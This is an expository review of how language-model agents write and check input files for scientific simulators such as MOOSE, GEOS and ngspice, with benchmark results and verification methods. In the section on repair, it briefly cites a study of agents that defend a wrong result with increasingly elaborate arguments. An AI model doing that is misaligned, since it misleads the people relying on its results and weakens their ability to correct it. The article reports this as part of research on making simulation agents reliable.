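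Many specialised languages have no suitable grammar. In *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*, Cheang, Hulette and Kumar (2026) had an agent work out grammars for three query languages, including the one for searching Amazon's cloud logs. Constrained decoding with these grammars improved results on eight of ten real tasks. The agent needed data from executing queries but not the documentation. For a simulator, the equivalent would be to run many small input files and record which ones the parser accepts.

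The main practical obstacle to constrained decoding is that it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which the companies behind most of the strongest models restrict. *Text2Model* (2026) therefore applies the grammar of MiniZinc, a language for optimisation problems, only after the model has finished writing.

Blocking a token can also do harm. In *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, Hedayati Pirouzan (2026) had gpt-4o-mini describe 150 electrical circuits in a format with 38 permitted component types. Three outputs broke the format. One was in Spanish prose, and the other two contained unsupported components, a relay and a zener diode. Constrained decoding would have blocked the word `relay`, but the model might then have chosen a switch, giving a circuit that runs but lacks the relay's coil. Hedayati Pirouzan's software instead stopped with an error that named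 the unsupported type, which is much more useful to the user. Another 30 circuits followed the format but failed a wiring check, the circuit simulator or both, and a grammar would have prevented none of those failures.

### Compiler messages during writing

Constrained decoding blocks a token without giving the model a reason, and the model can't change what it has already written. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a function in Rust, a general-purpose language with very strict rules. The function makes `tag` a reference to the start of a message, deletes that part and then tries to use `tag`, which Rust forbids. Constrained decoding would block the dot in `tag.`, but the best repair is to make `tag` a copy two lines earlier. Since the model can't do that, it has to continue in some valid but unnatural way.

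Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues instead run the compiler while the model is writing. A program adds the missing brackets and some placeholders to the unfinished code so that the ordinary compiler can check it. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could fix, the model receives the error message and starts again. This works with closed models because it needs only the text they produce. The table gives averages over seven models and two Rust tasks: translating C libraries and using recently changed library functions.

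| Compiler messages | Outputs with compile errors | Outputs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 26.4% |
| After the file was complete | 20.7% | 59.5% |
| Also during writing | 13.1% | 63.0% |

Most of the benefit came from having the compiler's messages at all. Providing them earlier removed over a third of the remaining compile errors but raised correctness by only 3.5 percentage points. The program that closes unfinished Rust code is about 5,000 lines long. Writing a similar program for a simulator would make most sense if its input files are long, because little work is wasted when an error is found only after a 50-line file is finished.

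### A simpler structure to fill in

An intermediate representation is a simpler structure between the request and the input file. The model fills it in, and ordinary code translates it. For the heated rod, it could look like this:

```
{ "problem": "steady heat conduction",
  "length": 1,
  "conductivity": 2,
  "heat_source": 8,
  "left_temperature": 0,
  "right_temperature": 0 }
```

The translator always writes the same MOOSE blocks with the correct object names, so the model cannot invent an object, misname a boundary or omit the `Executioner`. If every field is required, leaving out the temperature at the right end produces an error message, whereas in a MOOSE file the same omission insulates that end without warning. The translator would still accept a mistaken heat source of 80.

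*A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (Upadhyay and Reinhart, 2026) presents such a system for solid mechanics. A language model turns the request into a specification with a fixed set of fields. Ordinary code checks the specification, for example that material constants are positive and that supports keep the part from drifting away, and then selects one of five human-written solver templates. The model writes code only for geometries outside a catalogue of standard shapes.

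On 15 test requests, 9 specifications were valid on the first attempt and all 15 were valid after retries. The model chose the right type of problem every time and filled in 97.1% of the fields correctly. The other 2.9% can include valid numbers that the user didn't ask for. The prompt also includes instructions for filling some common gaps. For example, if a user asks for an "aerospace bracket" without stating a material, the model may choose aluminium 7075-T6. The specification records this choice, so a user who reads it can object.

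Hedayati Pirouzan's circuit format is another intermediate representation. It lists each component's type, value and connections, and ordinary code turns the list into input for the simulator ngspice. With this system, 88.7% of gpt-4o-mini's circuits ran, compared with 47.3% when the model wrote the simulator's input directly in one attempt. The system also let the model repair its circuits, but that explains only part of the difference, because 77.8% of a sample of 45 circuits ran before the model made any repairs. Of the 79 direct attempts that failed, 23 referred to a subcircuit that the file never defined, an error the translator can't produce.

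A program can also check a circuit written in this format for mistakes. Hedayati Pirouzan demonstrates this with two equal resistors in series across 5 volts, where the point between them should be at 2.50 V. If the far end of the second resistor connects to nothing, no current flows and ngspice reports 5.00 V without a warning. A simple rule that every connection point must join at least two pins catches the mistake. Of the 150 circuits, this kind of check rejected 16 that ngspice ran without an error or warning.

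A compact representation doesn't automatically make a weak model better. *SimuAgent* (Liang and Zhao, 2026) stores block diagrams for the simulator Simulink as short Python dictionaries, which cut one example from about 43,000 tokens to 2,700. But without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.3% in the framework and 26.6% without it, and the later gains came from training.

### Operating a simulator through commands

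With tool calls, the harness gives the language model commands such as `add_element`, `connect` and `set`, and the simulator's own code builds the simulation model, so the language model doesn't have to write a file. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) presents SimuLean, a simulator designed around tool calls. It performs discrete-event simulation, which follows parts through a factory and updates the system whenever something happens, such as a machine finishing a part.

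The benchmark has 18 tasks. A typical task is to find the output of a line of four machines, and how busy each machine is, given the average processing times and room for three parts between neighboring machines. The evaluators ran every finished model 100 times and compared it with their own reference model. Output and machine use had to agree within 5%, and queue lengths and waiting times within 15%, with enough statistical confidence to rule out luck.

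Claude Opus 5.5 produced a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts (86%). It made three attempts per task with each of two versions of the commands. A valid model took about two minutes and cost about a dollar. Opus and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each made 54 attempts with the newer version, and in all but three of these, the agent used only the commands and wrote no code.

Of the 243 attempts, including those with parts of the interface removed, 207 produced valid models, 6 reached the token limit, and 30 produced models that built and ran but gave wrong answers. SimuLean's automatic check that a model builds and runs therefore blocked no models. Half of the 30 errors came from a single task in which an operator takes a break. Using valid commands, the agents stopped the operator's machines but not the operator, so the simulator counted breaks as working time and reported the operator as busy 94% of the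 time instead of 88%. Another request said that demand had doubled, but the starting model already included the increase. All nine attempts doubled it again, also with valid commands.

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also had Opus write six of the tasks as Python code with SimPy, a small library for the same kind of simulation. All 18 SimPy attempts were valid, compared with 15 of 18 in SimuLean, and they used roughly a thirtieth of the tokens. All three SimuLean failures involved the operator's break. The SimPy instructions defined "busy" in a way that almost ruled out that mistake, so the difference in validity may mean little. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira conclude that commands make a model easier to trace, because each step is recorded, but do not make it more valid.

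This conclusion applies to a library that Opus already knows well, where commands had few coding errors to prevent. Commands might help more with a simulator whose language the model has hardly seen, but the study doesn't test that.

The same agent rebuilt a published model of a welding workshop from a 2,400-word description. Three SimPy versions agreed with each other, but their simulated time per product was about 6% longer than in the published model, which an expert had built. The difference came from an error in the expert's model, which had one operation occupying the wrong crane. After the correction, nine new agent-built models, three in SimPy and six in SimuLean, came within 0.4% of the expert's model. One of the researchers had helped to build the original model and wrote the description, so the request was unusually well informed.

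### Calculating values by rule: the GEOS study

In the studies above, the model still chose the numbers. For GEOS, the simulator of underground flow and rock deformation, Taverniers and colleagues at Stanford University also had ordinary code calculate every number they could write a rule for. The model interpreted the request, wrote the parts of the input file that no rule covered and proposed repairs. There are many ways to get a GEOS input file wrong, because the schema has roughly 275 element types and nearly 3,000 attributes.

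Their main experiment used two problems in underground carbon dioxide storage. In one, a plume of CO₂ rises through rock filled with salt water. In the other, one well injects CO₂ and another withdraws fluid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an input file ten times for each problem in each of four configurations, for a total of 80 attempts, with no repairs after a failed run. A simulation was accepted only if it finished, passed a set of physics checks and matched the request.

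| Configuration (20 attempts each) | Satisfied the schema | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 | 0 |
| With documentation, examples and instructions | 20 | 0 |
| With automatic corrections as well | 20 | 0 |
| With calculated values as well | 20 | 20 |

Documentation and examples completely solved the problem of form, but no simulation was accepted until rules supplied the values. The reason is that the request defines some numbers only indirectly. The starting pressure at height z has to support the weight of the salt water above it,

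p(z) = 101,325 Pa + g ∫ ρ dz′, from z up to 5,000 m,

where g is the acceleration of gravity and ρ is the water's density, which GEOS computes with a fluid model. None of the ten plume files had the requested starting pressure and temperature.

The well pressures depend on the same calculation. The injection well's pressure had to be between 1 and 1.2 times the starting pressure of the surrounding rock, and the other well's pressure had to be lower than the rock's. With a density of 1,000 kg/m³, the rock pressure 3 km below the top is about 29.5 MPa, so an injection well there needs a pressure between 29.5 and 35.4 MPa. A plausible round number can easily fall outside that range. Nine of the ten two-well files broke these limits, and the tenth failed an earlier pressure check. The rules calculate these pressures from GEOS's own fluid model.

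The automatic corrections matter once the calculated values are included, although they seem useless in the table. Taverniers and colleagues reran 20 saved files with calculated values. Without the corrections, 9 were accepted, and with them, all 20 were. Most of the files that failed without the corrections lacked a pressure calculation that the well rules needed.

The jump from 0 to 20 successes overstates how general the result is, because Taverniers and colleagues developed the rules on these same two problems. Even for these problems, 20 successes are consistent with a true success rate as low as 84%. The comparison also required Sonnet 4.6 to write the pressures directly into the file. A coding agent could instead write a short script to evaluate the integral, and the study doesn't show how often that would succeed.

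### Checks before and after the solver

The Stanford harness accepts a simulation only if it passes every check that applies. Missing data or a warning also prevents acceptance.

| Check | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Before solving | The file has the required elements and only permitted attributes |
| Admissible values | Before solving | The rock's density is positive |
| Input against request | Before solving | The injection rate and stopping time are those requested |
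| Physics | After solving | The CO₂ in the rock increased by the amount injected |
| Output against request | After solving | The final amount of CO₂ and the simulated duration are those requested |

An error during development showed why physics checks aren't enough. The request was to inject 2 kg of CO₂ per second for 1,460 days and then only monitor the site until day 3,650. The generated files injected 5 or 10 kg per second and didn't stop. The physics check compares the increase in stored CO₂, ΔM, with the amount that the simulation injected,

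ΔM = ∫ q dt,

where q is the injection rate in the file. This holds for any rate if the solver works properly, so the simulations passed. The request implies a total of about 252 million kg, whereas 10 kg per second up to day 3,650 would come to 12.5 times as much. Taverniers and colleagues then had a rule construct the injection schedule and added checks of the rate, the times and the stored amount against the request. Five new runs passed them all.

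They also planted seven errors in copies of a valid file, one per copy, and skipped the checks before solving. GEOS stopped on four of the files, and the physics checks caught a fifth. The other two simulations finished and passed. One had a negative density for solid rock, which the check after solving missed because it reads only the fluid's density. In the other, the layer that should seal in the CO₂ was as permeable as the storage rock. Its output matched the correct simulation's over the period simulated, so only a comparison of each layer with the request could reveal the error.

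Taverniers and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could make that comparison. They gave it twelve pairs of files, each with one valid file and one that contradicted the request. It found all twelve contradictions but approved only one of the twelve valid files and sent the rest for human review. They left it out of the harness's main tests because flagging nearly every file saves human reviewers little work.

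### Restricted repairs

Taverniers and colleagues limited what a repair may change because a regenerated file had lost the event that drives the solver. When a user supplies an existing file, the language model must name the exact attribute or element to edit. It may insert something only under one existing element, and delete something only if no other part of the file refers to it. The harness applies the edit to a copy, reruns the checks that come before solving, and keeps the old file if any fails. It doesn't retry the same edit for the same error, and it passes unresolved problems to an expert.

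The limits are looser for files that the language model wrote itself. The model may return a revised version of such a file, and a program rejects the revision if it has lost certain essential parts, such as a type of solver or all the wells. The program accepts changed values, so later checks have to catch any wrong numbers.

To test the strict version, Taverniers and colleagues planted three errors, one at a time, in two valid files. In the file for the two-well problem, they misdirected the reference to a well's controls or removed a table of rock properties whose values were in the request. In a second file, which also simulates how the rock deforms, they misnamed a solver. Each error stopped GEOS, and the model fixed each with a single edit. After the solver repair, pressure, stress and displacement matched the original simulation in all 495 comparisons. These tests show that a small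 repair can leave the rest of a file intact. They give little evidence of how often repair succeeds in general, because the researchers chose errors the harness already had a way to handle.

### The price of the rules

Rules cover only the problems their developers foresaw. Upadhyay and Reinhart need a new template, reviewed by an expert, for each additional kind of physics. Taverniers and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules for faults, the cracks along which blocks of rock press against each other. With those rules, the harness built and ran one fault simulation in 11 minutes from a description in ordinary language. Taverniers and colleagues don't claim that the harness would work on unfamiliar problems.

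Their results with OpenFOAM were weaker. They tested only the preparation of input files, without the rest of the harness. For a collapsing column of water, the model was given written instructions but no example case. Rules raised the pass rate from 10% to 50% for smooth flow and from 10% to 60% for turbulent flow. Suitable templates helped more than the rules, and all ten cases passed when the context included them.

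Rules were essential in a larger case, which simulates heat flowing through five regions and needs 56 files that are consistent with each other. Even with a complete working case to follow, the language model produced only about 43 of the files, and none of its five attempts ran. When rules supplied the missing files, all five ran and passed the checks.

Rules can also be wrong. One check in the GEOS harness compares the permeability in the request with the values in the file, and passes if any of them is within a factor of 12. It catches most unit-conversion errors but misses a tenfold mistake or a correct value in the wrong layer. Hedayati Pirouzan's wiring check counts the pins at each connection point but doesn't test whether a steady current can flow there. It therefore passed seven circuits that failed to run in ngspice, typically because a point joined only two capacitors.

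A wrong rule repeats its error in every file it touches, which is worse than an occasional slip by a language model. But the error is easier to find because it is consistent, and correcting the rule once fixes all later files. Writing the rules is also starting to take less effort. Claude Code and Codex helped write the GEOS routines and their tests, with the lead researcher directing and reviewing the work. Checking such rules can be worth the effort for an engineer who runs hundreds of similar simulations a year, but probably not for someone with a single unusual problem.

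## Simulations that run but solve the wrong problem

Without rules of this kind, an agent can deliver a file that runs without errors but describes the wrong system. The heated rod should have a conductivity of 2, a heat source of 8 and both ends held at a temperature of zero, which gives a peak temperature of 0.5 in the middle. The table shows the effect of three mistakes. The relative error measures how much the whole temperature curve differs from the correct one and is calculated as √(∫(u − u_correct)² dx / ∫u_correct² dx).

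| Mistake in the file | Computed temperature | Highest value | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2x(1 − x) | 0.5, in the middle | 0 |
| No heat source | 0 everywhere | 0 | 100% |
| Conductivity 1 instead of 2 | 4x(1 − x) | 1.0, in the middle | 100% |
| No condition at the right end | 2x(2 − x) | 2.0, at the right end | 316% |

The solver converges on all three. The conductivity mistake can even occur in a file that contains the right number:

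```
[Kernels]
  [conduction]
    type = Diffusion               # the term -u'', with no conductivity
    variable = u
  []
```

MOOSE's basic `Diffusion` object has no coefficient, so the rod behaves as if k were 1. The `Materials` block can still contain `thermal_conductivity = 2`, so an engineer who skims the file will see the expected value even though no object uses it.

### Why the solver converges

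The file is the solver's only source of information about the problem. MOOSE multiplies each term of the equation by a test function ψ, which can have any shape but is zero wherever the file fixes the temperature, and integrates over the rod. For the correct file this gives

R(u; ψ) = ∫ k u′ψ′ dx − ∫ qψ dx.

The conduction object contributes the first integral and the source object the second. The solver adjusts u until R is almost zero for every test function that the mesh allows, and then reports convergence.

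Deleting the source removes the second integral. The solver then has to make the first one zero, and u = 0 does that. Deleting the condition at the right end keeps both integrals, but ψ no longer has to be zero there. Integrating by parts then produces an extra term, k u′(1)ψ(1), which is zero for every ψ only if u′(1) = 0, meaning no heat flows through that end. MOOSE therefore treats an end without a condition as insulated. In each case the altered equation has exactly one solution, which the solver finds.

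The usual numerical checks pass as well. A finer mesh brings the result closer to the wrong curve. The heat balance holds because the rod still generates 8 units of heat and loses the same amount. With a conductivity of 1 it loses 4 through each end, and with the right end insulated it loses all 8 through the left. The mass balance in the GEOS example held at the wrong injection rate for the same reason. A manufactured solution would expose all three mistakes, but only because someone has chosen the correct answer in advance.

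### The MooseBench results

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* measures how often language models make such mistakes. The researchers wrote MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation requests, each paired with an expert's input file as the reference. Nearly half concern heat conduction, and the rest cover elastic and permanent deformation, flow in porous rock and phase-field problems. The requests describe the physics in an engineer's terms, without naming MOOSE objects. A typical request asks how a substance with a diffusivity of 0.1 m²/s spreads through a square metre in 2 seconds, with zero concentration on the left, a constant inflow from the right, and insulation at the top and bottom.

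Three models wrote one file per request. In a second setting, GPT-5.4 and six other models first listed the equations, conditions and values they found in the request, then wrote the file with that list in the context. In the table, a file contradicts the reference if at least one item definitely differs.

| Model | Matched the reference | Contradicted the reference | Partly uncheckable | All files that ran (of 220) |
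|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without a list* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 | 59 (41%) | 27 | 145 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 | 66 (59%) | 13 | 112 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 55 (60%) | 6 | 91 |
| *With its own list of the physics* | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 39 | 75 (57%) | 18 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 52 (67%) | 9 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29 | 73 (66%) | 8 | 110 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 37 | 97 (68%) | 9 | 143 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 75 | 40 (30%) | 18 | 133 |

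GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra wrote about the same number of runnable files, but Terra's matched the reference twice as often. Checking only whether the files ran would have made the two models look nearly equal. Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, wrote too few runnable files to compare.

These models had much less help than the agents in the earlier sections. They had no documentation, examples or error messages, and only one attempt. The researchers also set the GPT models' reasoning effort to "none". Longer reasoning reduced some numerical errors in the Exudyn study, so it might have helped here too. The 41% to 60% therefore shows how unreliable an execution check is for files that models write without help. It doesn't estimate how often a well-equipped coding agent would deliver a simulation that solves the wrong problem, which nobody has measured on this benchmark.

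A file counted as having run if MOOSE had started solving before the first error, or had reported no error within two seconds. This generous definition made little difference, since 39% to 56% of the files from the first three models that ran to completion also contradicted the reference. Letting MOOSE ignore parameters it didn't use may have mattered more, because a misnamed conductivity would leave the default value in place. A stricter run would have stopped on some of these files and reported errors that otherwise went unnoticed.

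Wrong coefficients were the most common problem. They appeared in 104 of the 180 contradictory files from the first three models, although the prompt had told the models to copy every value exactly and never to substitute 1.0. Boundary conditions were wrong in 83. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly got coefficients wrong, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more mistakes in boundary conditions. Just 7 of the 180 files had the right physics and differed only in the size of the region or the time simulated.

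### Recovering the equations from the file

The researchers checked the files with a program they call a verifier, which uses neither a solver nor a language model. It exploits the fact that each MOOSE object adds a known term to the equations, and works as follows:

1. It reads from the `Executioner` whether the problem is steady or changes with time.
2. It looks up each kernel in a table of 130 types and records the kind of term, the variable and the part of the mesh where the term applies. `HeatConduction` and `Diffusion` both count as diffusion, and `HeatSource` and `BodyForce` as sources.
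3. It follows references to materials and functions to find the value of each coefficient.
4. It records the boundary and initial conditions, and lists separately anything it can't interpret.
5. It removes differences of form that don't affect the physics, for example by adding up two diffusion terms for the same variable.
6. It pairs the recovered items with those of the intended problem and compares them. Two numbers agree if they differ by at most one part in a million.

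For a rod file that uses `Diffusion` and lacks a condition at the right end, the comparison would look like this:

| Item | Intended | Recovered from the file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of u | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 1 | Violated |
| Source for u | 8 | 8 | Satisfied |
| Left end | u = 0 | u = 0 | Satisfied |
| Right end | u = 0 | No condition | Violated |
| Time | Steady | Steady | Satisfied |

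A check can also be unresolved. If the file took its conductivity from a table of measurements, the verifier couldn't reduce it to a single number and would report that instead of using a guessed value. The verifier passes a file only if every check is satisfied and nothing is left uninterpreted. It also gives a score, which is the share of checks satisfied, weighted by the seriousness of the error. For example, a missing time derivative has a weight of 4 and a wrong coefficient has a weight of 0.7.

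To test the verifier, the researchers altered the expert files in two ways. They made 962 changes that did not affect the physics, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two, and the verifier's result stayed the same every time. A simpler program that compared objects and parameters directly raised 742 false alarms on the same files. They also made 1,313 changes to the physics, such as doubling a coefficient or reversing the sign of a reaction. The verifier accepted none of these. It flagged 1,286, left 9 unresolved and could not recover an equation from the other 18.

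The same team wrote the table of kernels, the expert files and the alterations, so a mistaken entry in the table could have gone unnoticed in all of them. To check for this, the team ran a sample of the alterations in MOOSE. All 77 harmless changes left the solution unchanged, and 75 of the 80 comparable harmful ones changed it. This is good evidence that the table is correct for the objects in the benchmark. The documented part of the table covers 762 of the 766 terms in the expert files, but the verifier would leave more checks unresolved for unfamiliar physics.

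A more serious limitation is that the comparison is literal, so a model that uses different units consistently or mirrors the geometry gets a violation, although an engineer might accept the file. The expert files also contained errors. MOOSE treats a positive reaction coefficient as consumption, but the experts had reversed the sign of 38 reaction terms in 34 of the 220 references. Until the researchers corrected these in a revision, a model that got the sign right would have failed the check.

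### Effects on the computed solution

Some violations might have no practical effect, so the researchers ran the first three models' files for 98 of the requests, chosen before any model had answered, and compared the results with those of the expert files at fixed points. Of the 294 files, 120 finished and could be compared. Most of the others failed, described a different region or time span, or had results that the researchers couldn't match to the expert file's.

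| Result of the check | Files compared | Median relative error | Error above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one violation | 63 | 193% | 56 |
| All checks satisfied | 48 | 0.004% | 6 |

The typical contradictory file was wrong by more than the size of the solution itself, much like the faulty rods. But we can't fully determine from the comparison how many of the violations were real mistakes, because a mirror image or a change of units also gives different numbers at the same points.

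In one exception, a file with a violation agreed almost exactly with the reference because the model had rewritten the stretching of an elastic bar as an equivalent diffusion problem, which the verifier didn't recognise. Two other files passed every check but differed from the reference by about 100%. They had the right equations, but their meshes were too coarse for a layer about 0.3 mm wide in which a substance diffuses and reacts. The expert files also used coarse meshes, so their results weren't reliable either. The verifier doesn't check meshes, so a file can pass by stating the right problem and still solve it inaccurately.

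The researchers made one rule more lenient after seeing early results. In a steady problem, a starting temperature is usually only the solver's first guess, so they stopped counting a different value as a violation. Without this change, the share of contradictory files for the first three models would have been 48% to 66%.

### Repair against a misread request

When the simulator reports no error, the verifier's findings can still give the language model feedback. In practice there is no expert file to compare with, so the verifier has to use the specification that the language model extracted from the request. The researchers tested this with seven models. Each repaired its own file once, using one of three kinds of feedback: an instruction to review the file, MOOSE's log, or the verifier's report. The table shows the change in the score, measured against the expert reference.

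| Model | Initial score | Own review | MOOSE's log | Verifier's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.811 | +0.004 | +0.008 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.620 | +0.005 | +0.017 | −0.013 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.759 | +0.004 | +0.016 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.798 | +0.018 | +0.007 | +0.042 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.793 | +0.021 | −0.019 | +0.004 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.193 | +0.060 | +0.038 | +0.070 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.236 | +0.052 | +0.062 | +0.076 |

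The verifier's report made the files of three models worse. Suppose a model writes a correct rod file, with a conductivity of 2 and a source of 8, but swaps the two numbers in its specification. The verifier correctly reports that the file and the specification disagree. The model then changes the file to match the wrong specification, and the peak temperature falls from 0.5 to 0.03. In 28 of the 35 cases where the report lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score, the model had introduced a real violation in this way while removing a supposed one. It never did this when it was instructed to review instead. The execution check would have favoured the harmful edits, because more of GPT-5.4's files ran after the report (143) than after its own review (138).

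The report can only help if the specification is right more often than the file when the two disagree. GPT-5.4 extracted the most accurate specifications of the seven models (0.825), but its files scored nearly as high, so a disagreement gave little indication of which was wrong. GPT-6 Luna's specifications (0.661) were worse than its files (0.759). The Qwen3 models' specifications were far better than their files, and the report helped. GPT-5.4 mini doesn't fit this pattern, so average accuracy can't fully explain when the report helps.

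The researchers then corrected the specifications of the three models that had scored worse with the report. They fixed a third of the errors, then two thirds, then every error they could match to the reference, and repeated the repair from the same starting files. The table shows the score with the report minus the score with the model's own review.

| Model | No errors corrected | One third | Two thirds | All correctable |
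|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.037 | 0.000 | +0.026 | +0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.018 | +0.025 | +0.041 | +0.047 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.048 | −0.021 | −0.001 | +0.012 |

This is strong evidence that the errors in the specification caused the harm. The models also gained little from reviewing their own files. Both kinds of prompt contained the corrected specification, but scores rose by 0.077 to 0.104 with the report and by only 0.010 to 0.039 with the model's own review. Asking an agent to reconsider can even be counterproductive. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes agents that defend a wrong result with increasingly elaborate arguments.

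Even with the full expert specification, the four models tested scored between 0.79 and 0.91 after one repair. The corrections came from the expert files, which a user with a new problem doesn't have. The user could read and correct the extracted specification, since it is shorter than the input file and contains no MOOSE syntax, but the study didn't test this.

### Extracting conditions from a description

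The same difficulty arises in discrete-event simulation. DEVS, the Discrete Event System Specification, describes each component by its states, how long it stays in each, and how it responds to events. Vasa, Sarjoughian and Yellig (2026), in *LLM-based Framework for Generating and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts*, had a language model turn a description into a list of such rules. A second request to a language model produced conditions that the rules should meet, and both went through a translation into logic. For a machine that processes jobs, one condition is

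(idle and job arrives) ⇒ busy.

A program then looks for a combination of true and false statements that obeys all the rules but breaks the condition. If none exists, the condition follows from the rules. Otherwise the language model receives the condition in words and revises its rules, up to a set number of times.

One test case was a telephone that can be off, on, searching for service, ready or active. The first version of its rules met 3 of 9 conditions. The second met 5, although it broke two that the first had met, and the third met only 3. The system kept the second version. One condition could not sensibly be met. It was supposed to require a phone to produce an output when a conversation ends, but the language model translated it as (a) ⇒ (o), which by the model's own list of symbols requires an active phone (`a`) to be off (`o`).

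Despite such errors, the loop helped overall. Vasa and colleagues tried eight language models on 14 descriptions. Of the 112 resulting models, 19 could reach a deadlock (a state they can never leave) before the corrections, and 11 could afterwards. The number with unreachable states fell from 17 to 4. The researchers rebuilt every model by hand in the language of a separate model checker and used that checker to find these faults, so the improvement doesn't depend on the extracted conditions.

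Deadlocks and unreachable states are usually faults whatever the request was, so an expert judged fidelity to the request by scoring individual transitions in eight of the more complex systems. After correction, Claude Opus 4.1's score for responses to outside events rose from 0.90 to 1.00 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.64 to 0.78, but three of the smaller language models got slightly worse. The score covers the transitions that a simulation model contains and seems to ignore missing ones. Before correction, the telephone could never become ready for a call, yet its responses scored 0.94. The logic also doesn't represent time, so a phone that searched for service for 20 time units instead of 2 would pass.

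### Languages that hide their equations

MOOSE suits this kind of checking unusually well. A program can recover the equations only if the input breaks down into separate terms, each with a known mathematical meaning. In FEniCS, the user writes the terms as formulas, so the rod's equation is visible in two lines:

```
a = k * dot(grad(u), grad(v)) * dx      # conduction
L = q * v * dx                          # source
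```

According to *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, the same approach should work for FEniCS, Firedrake, FreeFEM and FiPy, and mostly for Devito, although the researchers have built it only for MOOSE. For deal.II, a C++ library, a program would have to analyse the code that assembles the equations. An OpenFOAM case doesn't expose the terms of the equations, because the user selects a ready-made solver whose source code contains them. A checker could presumably still compare the boundary conditions and material values, which the case does list.

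A benchmark that can't check a simulation's equations can still check its final answer. *FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) had language models use COMSOL to solve 15 problems adapted from the software's tutorials, each with a single numerical answer. The best agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write and revise its solutions over 20 steps, and 88% of the lines executed. But only 2 of the 15 solutions produced a valid number, and only one of those was within 10% of the correct answer. That solution gave 20 °C, COMSOL's default temperature, when the correct answer was 18.3 °C, so the agent probably hadn't solved the problem. The 10% limit is also arbitrary for temperatures, because the percentage difference depends on the unit, and in kelvin the same two values differ by 0.6%.

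The contrast between 88% and 2 of 15 has a simpler explanation than the similar MooseBench result. If each line independently has an 88% chance of executing, a 30-line program runs completely about 2% of the time. Another test by Mudur and colleagues provides a better comparison. A coding agent attempted the same problems in ordinary Python and produced a valid number for 11 of them, 4 of which were within 10%. The researchers put this down to a lack of precision, because the agent had to write its own numerical methods. The models date from 2024, but the COMSOL problems were still hard for the newer agents that Shi and Zhang tested.

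A final number can also be roughly right by accident. In a staged test of the lithium diffusion study by Park and colleagues, 17.8% of the runs that reached the last stage failed that stage's checks but reported a value within a factor of two of the reference. The share fell to 7.5% when several language-model reviewers voted on each step.

### Checking behaviour instead of code

Comparing code with a reference is especially difficult in discrete-event simulation. In *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out that one description can have several valid simulators, which differ in their components and in how they behave in unusual cases. Overall results such as average waiting time are too coarse to show whether a simulator is correct, because one with wrong event logic can produce an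 average close to the reference, while a different average can come from another valid reading of the description.

Chen and colleagues therefore checked the log of events. Each generated program had to write down what happened, when and to which component, in a fixed format. Scripts then tested the log against rules from the description, for example that a customer's waiting and service times add up, or that no effect comes before its cause. The score is

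score = ½ (share of single-component rules met + share of rules between components met),

or zero if the program crashes, takes too long or writes an invalid log. The benchmark has seven scenarios, including a barbershop, a railway and an airlift. The table shows the results for the researchers' own system, which plans the components first and then writes each one, without running any code. The last column divides the second by the first, to show how well the working programs followed the rules.

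| Model | Ran with a valid log | Score | Score of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Llama-4-17B | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Every program from Llama-4-17B ran and produced a valid log, but on average they followed less than a third of the rules. GPT-5.2's working programs followed nearly all of them. Checking only whether programs ran would have ranked the weakest model first. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only seven scenarios, with large differences between them, but the reversal is too large to be an accident. The requests were also unusually complete, at 500 to 1,000 words each. Chen and colleagues made them this strict to test how well models write code separately from how well they interpret vague requests, and took the rules from existing models.

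A user without such rules might ask a language model to write them. Mughees, Sudheerbabu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*. They worked with Functional Mock-up Units (FMUs), which are compiled simulation models that companies exchange without revealing the equations inside, so a tester can only vary the inputs and observe the outputs.

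Their example was the oil cooler of a ship's engine. GPT-4.1 read the interface description and the written specification, then proposed tests. In one test, the engine load jumps from 50% to 90%, and the oil has to settle within one degree of its 70 °C target in the allotted time. Over six runs without human review, 25 of the 54 tests were valid. Some of the others did not capture the intended behaviour, and some relied on unrealistic expectations, so a correct simulation could fail them. When an expert reviewed the proposals at each stage and discarded the bad ones, nearly all the remaining tests were valid. Six of the reviewed tests detected 47 of 70 artificial faults in the outputs, compared with 48 for tests the expert wrote by hand.

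## What a benchmark success rate says about reliability

Published success rates for simulation agents range from 0% to 100%, partly because benchmarks count different things as success. The table lists the main criteria, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Criterion | Example | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator exits without an error | Li and colleagues' 200 MOOSE requests | Any equation, condition or value that the simulator accepts |
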